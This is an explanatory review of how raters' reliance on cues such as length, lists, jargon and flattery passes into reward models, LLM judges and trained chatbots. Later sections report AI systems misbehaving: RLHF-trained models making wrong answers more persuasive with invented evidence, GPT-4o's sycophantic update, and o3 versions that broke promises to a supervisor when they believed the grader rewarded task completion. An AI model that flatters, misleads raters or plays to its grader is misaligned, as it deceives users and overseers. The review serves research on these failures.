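The PRISM results are more consistent with poor measurement than with raters having no insight into what sways them. Participants' stated priorities seemed useless when Chen and colleagues compared them with text features that barely reflected participants' perceptions, but the priorities predicted ratings when they measured those perceptions more directly. However, the better measure was an average over many people, so part of its advantage may come from being less noisy. It also used only perceptions of answers that participants had already chosen as the best.

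The results don't show whether raters know how much length sways them, because the survey never asked about length. The 7% who asked for shorter answers evidently had some idea of their own taste. The others may not have noticed that longer answers got higher scores, or they may have noticed and approved.

A direct test would be to ask raters how much length, headings, refusals and other visible features affect their choices, then compare their answers with estimates based on many of their actual choices. The test should also include the control that Nisbett and Wilson proposed, in which other people guess how much each feature affects the same rater. If raters were no more accurate than the guessers, they would only be repeating common beliefs about what people like.

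A rater who correctly reported how much each cue swayed them could still be wrong about how well the cues indicate a good answer, for example by believing that long answers are more accurate.

### How much do raters differ?

Participants differed consistently in the weights they gave to several features, most of all length. After Chen and colleagues adjusted for how widely each person spread their scores, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of people would prefer the shorter answer, all else being equal. The weight also varied by 0.17 from one conversation to the next, so someone who usually likes long answers could often want a short one.

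People also differed in how they treated refusal language, broken-off text, lists, and figures and capitalised words. For the other seven features, including caution phrases and similarity to the prompt, the evidence of stable differences was weak or absent. The findings depend on a statistical model, and a method with fewer assumptions was too imprecise to confirm the findings about length.

However, six conversations are far too few to estimate one person's weights. The average participant scored 21 answers, and after the regression removes the average of each conversation, about 15 independent differences remain for estimating twelve weights. When the researchers split each person's conversations into random halves and estimated the weights in each half, the two sets of estimates correlated only 0.02 on average.

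That near-zero correlation doesn't rule out stable differences. Chen and colleagues simulated participants who differed as much as the model had estimated, and the halves still correlated only 0.044 for length. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take roughly 250 conversations per person, by the standard formula for how reliability grows with more data. An experiment that deliberately varied the features, as Morris and colleagues did with homes, would need fewer.

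For the same reason, personal information hardly helped predict which answer someone would prefer. A model that used the same weights for everyone correctly predicted the preferred answer in 65.8% of pairs. Adding the requests from a person's other conversations raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points. No other kind of personal information helped more, and demographic information made the predictions worse. A more flexible model that still treated everyone alike raised accuracy by 1.11 points.

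### Would the same rater choose the same answer again?

Some of the mismatch between what people say and what they choose may arise because their choices change. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small repeat test. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, and one answer in each pair used stored information about them. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

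| First judgment | Preferred the same answer again |
|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

With only 75 comparisons, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 57% to 79%, and the range would be wider if it accounted for there being only ten participants. The difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the 24 changes may have been moves to a tie rather than reversals. The researchers still considered the slight preferences too inconsistent and left them out when training and testing their reward model.

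A simple calculation shows how much inconsistency 68% implies. Suppose that a rater leans towards one answer in each pair and picks it with probability p each time, independently and without ties. The two choices agree when the rater picks the favoured answer both times or the other answer both times:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68

This gives p = 0.80, so someone who knew exactly which way the rater leaned would still predict a single choice correctly only 80% of the time. A rater's description of their own weights can't predict choices better than that, even if it is completely accurate.

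Repeating a test doesn't show why people change their minds. They may have read one answer more carefully the second time, or their needs may have changed. They may also never have had a settled preference, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue. A rater who chooses the same answer both times may have missed the same error each time.

### What a rater's reasons are good for

PRISM participants' stated reasons for choosing an answer closely matched how they perceived it. When participants rated an answer as more factual, they also tended to say that factuality had mattered more in their choice (a standardised association of 0.55). The association between stated reasons and answer length was only 0.045. But participants rated the answer and their reasons for choosing it at the same time, on similarly worded questions, which may account for part of the close match.

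The reasons raters gave were also far more consistent than the captured weights. Between random halves of a person's conversations, the importance they gave each quality correlated at 0.55 to 0.76. This consistency doesn't prove that the reasons are accurate, because a rater with a fixed theory of what makes an answer good would give the same reasons each time even if they were inaccurate.

Reasons are still useful as a record of what the rater believed, because they let a developer distinguish between votes that would otherwise look the same. If a rater chooses a false answer and says it was more factual, the rater probably missed the error. If the rater says both answers were equally factual but the chosen one was easier to read, the developer learns that the vote was about style.

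Developers have to analyse many choices, or vary length and formatting experimentally, to find out whether those features influenced a rater's choice. They can also ask raters about a feature directly, for example whether the answer should have been shorter. PRISM's participants revealed more about how much length mattered to them when asked directly than when they ranked abstract qualities.

Asking raters for evidence avoids most of the problems of relying on them to know what swayed them. A rater who says the cake-pan answer "was more accurate" is only reporting an impression. If the rater has to write down the area of each pan, anyone can check the figures without knowing what influenced the choice.

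## What does a reward model learn from ratings that follow cues?

A reward model can give a cue several times the weight that raters gave it. This happens when the model is worse than the raters at recognising quality and uses the cue to compensate. Most of the evidence comes from comparing reward models with human preferences. A few tests, mainly on maths and factual questions, also check which answer is correct.

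In lens model terms, a reward model is a second judge, and the rewards it assigns are its judgments. Researchers can estimate its cue weights the same way they estimate a human rater's. This is easier with a reward model because fatigue doesn't limit how many answers it can score.

### How a small weight becomes a large one

Suppose raters judge answers by their quality, q, and by one surface cue, c, such as neat headings:

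rating = a q + b c + noise

Quality, q, and the cue each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They correlate at r, perhaps because the stronger models in the collection also use more headings. The reward model can count headings exactly, but it can only estimate quality roughly. Its estimate, s, equals q plus random error. The reliability of the estimate, k, is the share of its variance that comes from quality, and ranges from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect).

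Training looks for the weights on s and c that best predict the ratings. The model can reproduce the b c part exactly by giving the cue a weight of b. For the a q part, it has to estimate q from s and c. Call the best weights for that estimate u and v. Whatever the estimate misses must be uncorrelated with both s and c, or other weights would do better. This gives two equations:

u / k + r v = 1

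r u + v = r

Their solution is

u = k (1 − r²) / (1 − k r²)

v = r (1 − k) / (1 − k r²)

The model's total weight on the cue is therefore

b + a r (1 − k) / (1 − k r²)

If a = 1, b = 0.1, r = 0.4 and k = 0.3, the weight is 0.1 + 0.28 / 0.952 = 0.39, about four times the raters' own. The table shows how the weight changes with the reliability of the model's reading. The last column is the average rise in the model's score when quality rises by one standard deviation and the cue stays the same.

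| Reliability, k | Weight on the cue | Effect of quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same weights as the raters) | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

The raters rewarded good answers, which tended to have headings. The model often failed to detect quality directly, so it used headings to predict it and gave them part of the weight the raters had given to quality. If one answer is better by one standard deviation and the other has one standard deviation more headings, the raters favour the better answer by 1 to 0.1, while at k = 0.3 the model favours the one with more headings by 0.39 to 0.26.

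This happens even if raters don't like the cue. If they are indifferent to headings (b = 0), the model's weight is still 0.29, and if they slightly dislike them (b = −0.1), it is 0.19. The direction of the effect depends on how headings correlate with answer quality in the training data. If headings went with worse answers (r = −0.4), a model trained on raters who mildly liked headings would give them a weight of −0.19.

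These weights are the best available for predicting ratings of ordinary answers, so a test on similar answers would not reveal any errors. The errors appear when someone adds headings to an answer without improving it. Statisticians face the same problem when they adjust for a badly measured confounder. *Accounting for Expected Adjusted Effect* gives a formula showing that, if the measurement is unreliable enough, the adjustment barely changes the original correlation.

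The derivation assumes that the model measures the cue exactly, that its errors about quality are random and unrelated to the cue, and that it has plenty of data. It also assumes that raters recognise quality better than the model does. If raters also miss errors in the answers, q must stand for quality as they perceive it. A cue that hides errors from raters, as an assertive tone seems to, then has a higher r than its real validity justifies. The value of k is only illustrative because none of the studies below measured it.

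Real reward models are neural networks trained on choices, and they may rely on easy cues even more than the linear version suggests. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) trained models on artificial data with two features, one more predictive and the other easier to extract. Linear models were relatively unbiased, but networks with just one hidden layer relied too much on the easier feature. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that networks learned a shortcut more readily when it correlated more strongly with the correct label, which matches the role of r.

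At the other extreme, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses a reward model with unlimited data and no restriction on its form. If the raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the model reproduces their preferences exactly, so it rewards agreement with a false belief, on average, only if the raters did. This corresponds to k = 1, where the model copies the raters' bias without adding to it.

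Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the answers that agreed got a higher average reward. The test had no human ratings of the same answers, so it can't show whether the models copied this bias from raters or training added it.

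### People and reward models on the same rewritten answers

To separate the two, researchers need to change a cue on its own and show the result to both people and reward models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add one feature, then rewrote that version to remove it, so both versions in a pair were GPT-4o rewrites. Each feature had 100 pairs, with three human judgments per pair. Crowdworkers judged four of the features, and the researchers judged vagueness because the questions were technical.

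People's choices had an average correlation of −0.12 with the added feature, so they mildly disliked it. For the reward models, the average correlation was +0.36. The reward models chose lists 89.5% of the time, and people chose them about as often. But people preferred the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, compared with 60.1% for the reward models. For jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%.

All four reward models were trained on the same public preference dataset, and Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its answer pairs. When only one answer was structured as a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time.

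Jargon is the cue that best fits the derivation. In ordinary data, answers with jargon won slightly more often than not, perhaps because they also contained more expertise. When the rewriting added only jargon, people rejected it, but the reward models still chose it almost half the time. This doesn't prove amplification, because the people who judged the rewritten pairs didn't produce the training data, some of which came from language models. Jargon may also be more noticeable when it is the only difference between two answers.

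Bharadwaj and colleagues also report that the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. This figure partly reflects disagreement among the people. On the paper's measure of agreement, three people choosing at random between two answers would score 75%. The raters scored 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy, so on many of those pairs the majority choice mostly depended on who was asked. It is safer to compare the overall rates at which people and models chose the added feature, because those rates average over many pairs.

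### Training against the cue

In the derivation, the extra weight comes from the correlation between the cue and quality, so adding pairs in which the worse answer has the cue should reduce that weight. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original choice as the label. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature. For lists and jargon, they also included some ordinary Arena pairs.

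Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The improvement was uneven. The table shows the change in disagreement in percentage points.

| Feature | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
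| Lists | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

The models clearly improved only on vagueness and jargon. The new pairs always train a model to score the feature lower, which helps when it had scored the feature higher than people did. The models already matched people's preferences on lists and scored sycophancy slightly lower than people did, so the extra training made them score both too low compared with people's preferences. Scoring sycophancy lower than people do might still be good for accuracy, but this study didn't check whether the answers were correct.

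### How few biased pairs are enough

A reward model can learn to give a cue a large weight even when very few training pairs contain it. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) removed every pair containing bold type or lists from a training set, then added a small number of pairs that were identical except for the formatting, always labelling the formatted version as the winner. They trained separate reward models for bold and lists and tested each on 200 new pairs of the same kind. An unbiased model would choose the formatted version about half the time.

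| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Chooses bold | Chooses lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The full dataset had 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs. That was enough to move the preference for lists from 51% to 71.5%.

This small number of pairs was enough because nothing else in the data contradicted them. The rest of the training set contained no lists, and in the added pairs the list was the only possible explanation for the choice. 100 biased votes would matter much less in ordinary data, where some lists win and others lose. The experiment applies better to new or unusual features, such as a style of emoji that only one model uses, because a few enthusiastic raters could determine how much weight the reward model gives them.

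Zhang and colleagues also tested seven existing models on pairs of answers that differed only in formatting. Six of them preferred the answer with bold text in 77.5% to 99.25% of pairs, but their preference for emojis ranged from 15% to 97.25%. One reward model had been trained further to remove several other biases. It chose bold less often than the original version did (77.5% compared with 95.5%) but chose lists more often (84% compared with 68.5%).

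One way to keep a reward model from learning to prefer formatting is to delete every formatted answer from the data. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, this removed 57% of the pairs, and the resulting model judged other qualities less well. Training the model to produce two scores, one that captures the effect of formatting and one that is kept uncorrelated with it, worked better. With a refinement for rare features, this method cut the preference for bold from 89.0% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53.0%, with little loss elsewhere.

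### What persists in current reward models

Developers have known about length bias for years, and some now select their training data to prevent it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four recent reward models and an older one, DeBERTa, on questions with known answers. Their results can therefore show whether a cue makes the models' judgments less accurate, which most of the studies above can't.

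For school maths problems, they compared a wrong answer of about 184 words with a correct one of about 171 words, and then with a wordy version of the correct one that averaged 477 words. DeBERTa chose the correct answer far more often when it was wordy, while several of the newer models chose it less often. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also found that standard reward models gave longer maths answers lower rewards, although harder problems may explain part of that.

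The derivation predicts this if the selected training data contain many long answers that lose. But the reversal doesn't hold for every kind of question. Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models, still gave longer answers higher rewards on a general test set, with a correlation of 0.27. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, allow for this by defining a reward model's reliance on a cue as a property of the model and the set of answers together, so a weight measured on maths problems may not apply to advice.

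The penalty for hedging is more consistent. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer, all five models preferred a plain wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. Hedging the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Raters also rate answers lower when they express doubt, so the models may have learned the penalty from them.

Users' suggestions also swayed all five models. Fein and colleagues tested each model only on questions it had judged correctly when the user expressed no view, then added a suggestion from the user. The table shows how often the model preferred the suggested answer.

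| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

The three Skywork models were trained the same way, starting from different language models. They gave way to a wrong suggestion between 24% and 43% of the time, so the ratings alone don't determine the weights. The smallest model gave way most often, which fits the idea that a model that is worse at judging quality relies more on cues, though three models are too few to establish it.

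Reward models probably give weight to some cues that raters don't use. The models' choices changed with the order in which a question listed its options. Their rewards also correlated weakly, at about 0.1 on average, with how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models. Raters may have liked some models' styles, but the correlation could also come from the language model on which the reward model was built.

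Fein and colleagues then tried to remove each bias by finding one direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to the cue and deleting it. This reduced the effects of length and hedging, and of option order in three of the models, with almost no loss of general accuracy. It didn't work for sycophancy, because deleting the direction also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right. That side effect is hard to avoid if a reward model uses the user's opinion as evidence of the truth.

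Tests built from human votes give lower scores but are harder to interpret. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) assembled Arena pairs in which style favored one answer and the voter chose the other. Five reward models agreed with the voter 33% of the time on average (range 20% to 51%). A model that perfectly copied the average voter's preferences would also do badly on these pairs, because they were selected as exceptions to how voters usually choose. The low scores therefore show that the models follow style, but not that they follow it more than people do.

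### LLM judges have their own weights

Developers often save money by using an LLM judge instead of people to choose between answers. A reward model trained on those choices picks up the judge's cue weights instead of human raters', and can amplify them in the same way.

LLM judges can differ greatly from people. On Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten pairs, three LLM judges preferred the more sycophantic version about 75 to 85% of the time, while people were split roughly evenly. Length and vagueness produced the largest disagreements. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 usually preferred bold type and lists more strongly than people did, and that it also favoured emojis and links, which people did not. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* found that LLM judges also differ from people over citations.

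People and LLM judges may also perceive different traits in an answer, before they weigh those traits. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), both rated the AI's behaviour in 300 samples of output. Their ratings of individual samples correlated at 0.60 for how guarded the AI was but only 0.14 for how deferential it was. An LLM judge that can't detect deference as people do is a poor choice for checking for sycophancy.

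LLM judges also differ from one another, and policy capturing works much better with them than with people. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 LLM judges choose between the answers in 50,013 pairs and separately compare them on 87 attributes, such as clarity and detail. With so many judgments, the weights estimated from separate halves of a judge's data had a reliability of 0.91 to 0.99, whereas those for PRISM's participants barely correlated.

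The weights that different judges gave to the attributes had an average correlation of only 0.61. Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, so much of their disagreement came from how they weighted the attributes. But in those cases they agreed least about factual accuracy, the quality that developers most need a judge to recognise. They agreed on it only 64.2% of the time, when chance would give about 50%.

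Giving labellers the same written principles doesn't remove these differences. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), several language models labelled answers under the same constitution, a document of principles written for Claude that explicitly discourages sycophancy. When weights were fitted to each model's choices, the weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS.

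A judge can respond to information that isn't part of the answer. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labeled each of two stories as written by a person or by a language model. GPT-4o chose the first story 78% of the time when it was labeled as a person's and the second as a language model's, and 62% of the time when the labels were swapped. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 83% and 61%. The labels had a much smaller effect when the models judged answers to everyday questions, where swapping them changed GPT-4o's choices by 4 percentage points and Gemini's by 6.

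Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, describe these differences with a formula much like the one for raters above:

judge's score = β × human preference + γ × features of the answer

Here γ is the extra weight that the LLM judge gives a feature beyond its weight in people's preferences. If people favor lists slightly and the judge's scores favor them strongly, γ is only the difference. Maia Polo and colleagues argue that a developer who wants a judge to match people should remove only that difference, because removing all credit for lists would create a new disagreement. Matching people doesn't make the judge more accurate than they are.

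## What changes in a model trained on such ratings?

Training most changes the features of a model's answers that earn reward and that the model can easily vary. A model can add headings to any answer, but it can't state a fact it hasn't learned, so a small reward for headings may change its answers more than a larger reward for correctness. Most of the evidence shows what training rewarded or what users preferred. One experiment and a later re-examination of it also measured whether the answers were correct.

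### Why the easiest cues move furthest

Developers usually subtract a penalty for departing from the starting model, because a model that chases reward without limit can end up writing nonsense that the reward model happens to score highly. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − b × KL

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. It is the average, over the trained model's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. Here b is the strength of the penalty, whereas in the last section it was the raters' weight on a cue.

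For each possible answer y to a prompt, the ideal trained model has

new probability = old probability × exp(r(y) / b) / Z

where r(y) is the answer's reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, put this formula into the quantity above, which then equals b log Z minus b times the divergence between the trained model and the formula. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two match, so no other model can do better. With b = 0.1, an extra 0.1 of reward makes an answer 2.7 times as likely relative to its rivals as it was before, and an extra 0.5 makes it 148 times as likely.

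Now suppose that a feature x, such as length, is normally distributed over the starting model's answers to a prompt, with mean m and standard deviation s. It is independent of the other rewarded features and adds w x to the reward. After the reweighting, its distribution is proportional to

exp(−(x − m)² / (2s²) + w x / b)

Completing the square gives another normal distribution with the same standard deviation and a mean of

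m + w s² / b

The mean therefore shifts by w s² / b, which is w s / b standard deviations. The table gives the shift for b = 0.1.

| Feature | Weight, w | Standard deviation, s | Shift in the mean | Shift in standard deviations | Gain in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface cue | 0.2 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Correctness | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.36 | 1.2 | 0.14 |

The reward model weights correctness twice as heavily as the cue, yet the cue shifts more than correctness does and accounts for almost three-quarters of the gain in reward. Halving b doubles both shifts.

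The standard deviation here describes how much the model's attempts at one prompt differ. A model can write 50 words or 500 about almost anything, but if it has a fact wrong, it will probably repeat the error in most attempts.

The same thing happens when a feature is either present or absent. If correct answers score 0.1 higher than wrong ones and b is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.7. A model that was right half the time becomes right 73% of the time, while one that was right 1% of the time reaches only 2.7%. Shapira and colleagues prove that the shift is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of the starting model's answers that have the feature. A model that almost never agrees with a particular false belief will therefore still rarely agree with it after training, even if agreement scores slightly higher.

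Training can also increase a feature that has no weight in the reward, if that feature correlates with a rewarded cue. For example, if list use has no weight, a standard deviation of 1, and a correlation of 0.5 with the cue in the table, it rises by 1 standard deviation. This effect can help as well as harm, because rewarding a cue that correlates with correctness also raises correctness, provided that the model gets some attempts right and others wrong.

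Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward predicts if agreement with users' mistakes will increase or decrease. They divided questions into those where agreeing with the mistake received a higher average reward and those where correcting it did. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidate answers grew, agreement became more common in the first group and less common in the second.

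Training only approximates the formula. It adjusts one network for all prompts and usually stops before reaching the ideal, and extra length eventually stops earning more reward. A shift of 2 standard deviations would make the average answer longer than about 98% of the starting model's answers, so the reward model would be scoring answers unlike most of those it was trained on.

Word choice is among the easiest features to change. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces its models' frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins to a reward signal used in training ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The habit also spread to other personalities during training.

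### Length in early experiments

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the gain in reward came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on three sets of preferences. The WebGPT set came from human raters, the Stack set from upvotes on technical questions, and the RLCD set from a language model instructed to write good and bad answers.

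To separate the effect of length from other changes, the researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each band. Gains within a band couldn't come from answers moving to a longer one. They also trained models with a reward based only on length, which increased until an answer reached a target length and then fell. LLM judges compared both kinds of trained model with the starting model.

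| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after normal training | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came with longer answers. Only roughly 2% of it remained when answers of similar length were compared, and that figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training fell in the same length bands. With a stronger penalty for departing from the starting model, the lengths overlapped more and the share was 15%. Answers in the Stack set were already close to the length limit, so the model had less to gain by writing more.

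The WebGPT reward model was also inaccurate. It picked the answer that raters had preferred only 61.5% of the time, and its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with answer length. We would expect both results from a reward model that relies on length because it can't detect quality well.

The LLM judges may have favoured long answers themselves, so the win rates are not firm evidence that a reward model adds nothing beyond a word count. The length-trained models had also improved in some way besides length. On WebGPT they wrote 118 tokens on average and won 56% of comparisons, whereas picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave 141 tokens and won 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetition, so the model had to reach the target length by being more descriptive. When they removed the penalty, the win rate fell to 53%.

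None of these figures measure whether the longer answers were correct. The models are also old, and some newer reward models give longer maths answers lower scores, so the figures shouldn't be taken as estimates for current chatbots.

### More convincing but no more correct

Wen and colleagues measured correctness on two tasks with known answers: questions about long passages and programming problems. They compared models of about 7 billion parameters before and after RLHF. On the passage questions, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people hired through Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged these arguments, and ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and paid raters more for correct judgments.

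They trained the passage model in two ways, once with a reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments and once with a reward model based on Arena votes. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because students in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own. In the table, false acceptance is the share of wrong answers that raters judged correct, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

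| Task and source of reward | Change in raters' approval | False acceptance before | False acceptance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Raters' approval rose although the correctness of the answers barely changed. When the reward was based on judgments of arguments, raters' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, above the 50% expected from random guessing. Raters used the full three minutes on passages and spent slightly longer on programs than before, so they weren't trying less hard.

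The trained models' wrong arguments were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more believable. In one case, a rater accepted a wrong answer because of a statistic the model had made up. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded actual correctness, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled raters far less often.

### What the later re-examination found

A flaw in the experiment probably inflated these effects. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the experiment's code cut the passages to a small fraction of their length during training. They estimate that 86 to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models saw none of the passage, only the question, the two options and the model's argument.

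In terms of the reweighting formula, the reward for correctness was close to zero, and the model usually could not work out the correct answer, so a persuasive style was almost the only way to earn more reward.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used Arena votes, but with full passages, a newer model and written reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the full passage.

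They didn't repeat the study with human raters or rerun the other two settings, so we don't know whether the corrected model's remaining errors would still be unusually convincing. The programming result has a weaker version of the same problem. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that was hard to check.

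In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and his co-authors say that such shortening is common in training software. They also say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. This is partly fair, because many real raters are in that position. But even a hurried rater can search the passage for a quotation, which a reward model can't do without the passage.

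The human results still show that training can make wrong answers more convincing when the reward can't distinguish right from wrong. They are weak evidence of how often this happens when the reward model has the information it needs to make that distinction.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on Friday, April 25, 2025. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was behaving badly. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

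OpenAI believes that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, together with other changes, weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes the clicks sometimes favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Weights from different signals add up, so a modest new signal can reverse the direction of training. Suppose the main signal gives agreement a weight of −0.10 and the clicks give it +0.15. With b = 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, the main signal alone would make answers 1 standard deviation less agreeable. Together, the two signals have a weight of +0.05 and would make answers half a standard deviation more agreeable. These numbers are invented because OpenAI hasn't published the real ones.

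The tests before release were poorly suited to catching the problem. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their clicks, their choices between answers and how they used the model. Those users liked it, but a test based on users' approval has the same weakness as a reward based on it, so the test couldn't independently confirm that the model had improved. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy, though some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called that the wrong decision.

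OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and the company hasn't shown what would have happened without the clicks. Still, its account fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues, who expect more sycophancy when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the answers, because that person may believe the mistake in the prompt.

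### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

Earlier that month, Meta had released its Llama 4 models. The software developer Willison records in *Llama 4* that Meta's announcement reported a score of 1417 on Arena, then called LMArena, for "an experimental chat version" of the Maverick model. Meta released a different version for download.

In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta described this version as "optimized for conversationality". Arena also changed its rules for developers and published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the model's answers in these contests were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. AI News reported that the downloadable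 version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when Arena tested it.

Because both versions came from the same family and faced the same kind of voters, the case suggests that tuning a model for conversation can raise its ranking a great deal. The experimental version ranked lower when Arena controlled for style, so length and formatting explain some of its success. But Meta's statements don't explain how it tuned the model, and the rankings don't show whether either version was more often correct.

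### Learning a cue or learning to please a grader

Training can make a model use headings out of habit, without the model learning why they earned reward. Or the model could learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader wants and supplying it. Both models would write the same answers as long as the grader likes headings. If they came to believe that the grader dislikes headings, only the model with the habit would keep using them.

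In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used this difference as a test. They call the second tendency reward-seeking and measure it by how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. To change those beliefs, they trained the model further on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that described the grader's preferences as fact. Just telling the model what the grader wants wouldn't work well, because it might recognise a test or disbelieve the claim.

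A model that learns the grader likes a certain style may adopt it because it infers that users like it too, not to please the grader. To distinguish these explanations, Højmark and colleagues made two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader prefers, say, single quotation marks in code while the company's leadership prefers double ones, and the other learned the reverse. The difference in how often the copies use single quotation marks shows whose preference the model follows.

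They applied the test to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions more strongly favored the grader over users, leadership or an invented EU law. When neither party was the grader, the tendency to follow one over the other changed much less during training, so the models hadn't simply become more responsive to authority in general.

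In another test, the documents put finishing a task in conflict with honesty. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table, from the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, shows how often the model broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
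|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

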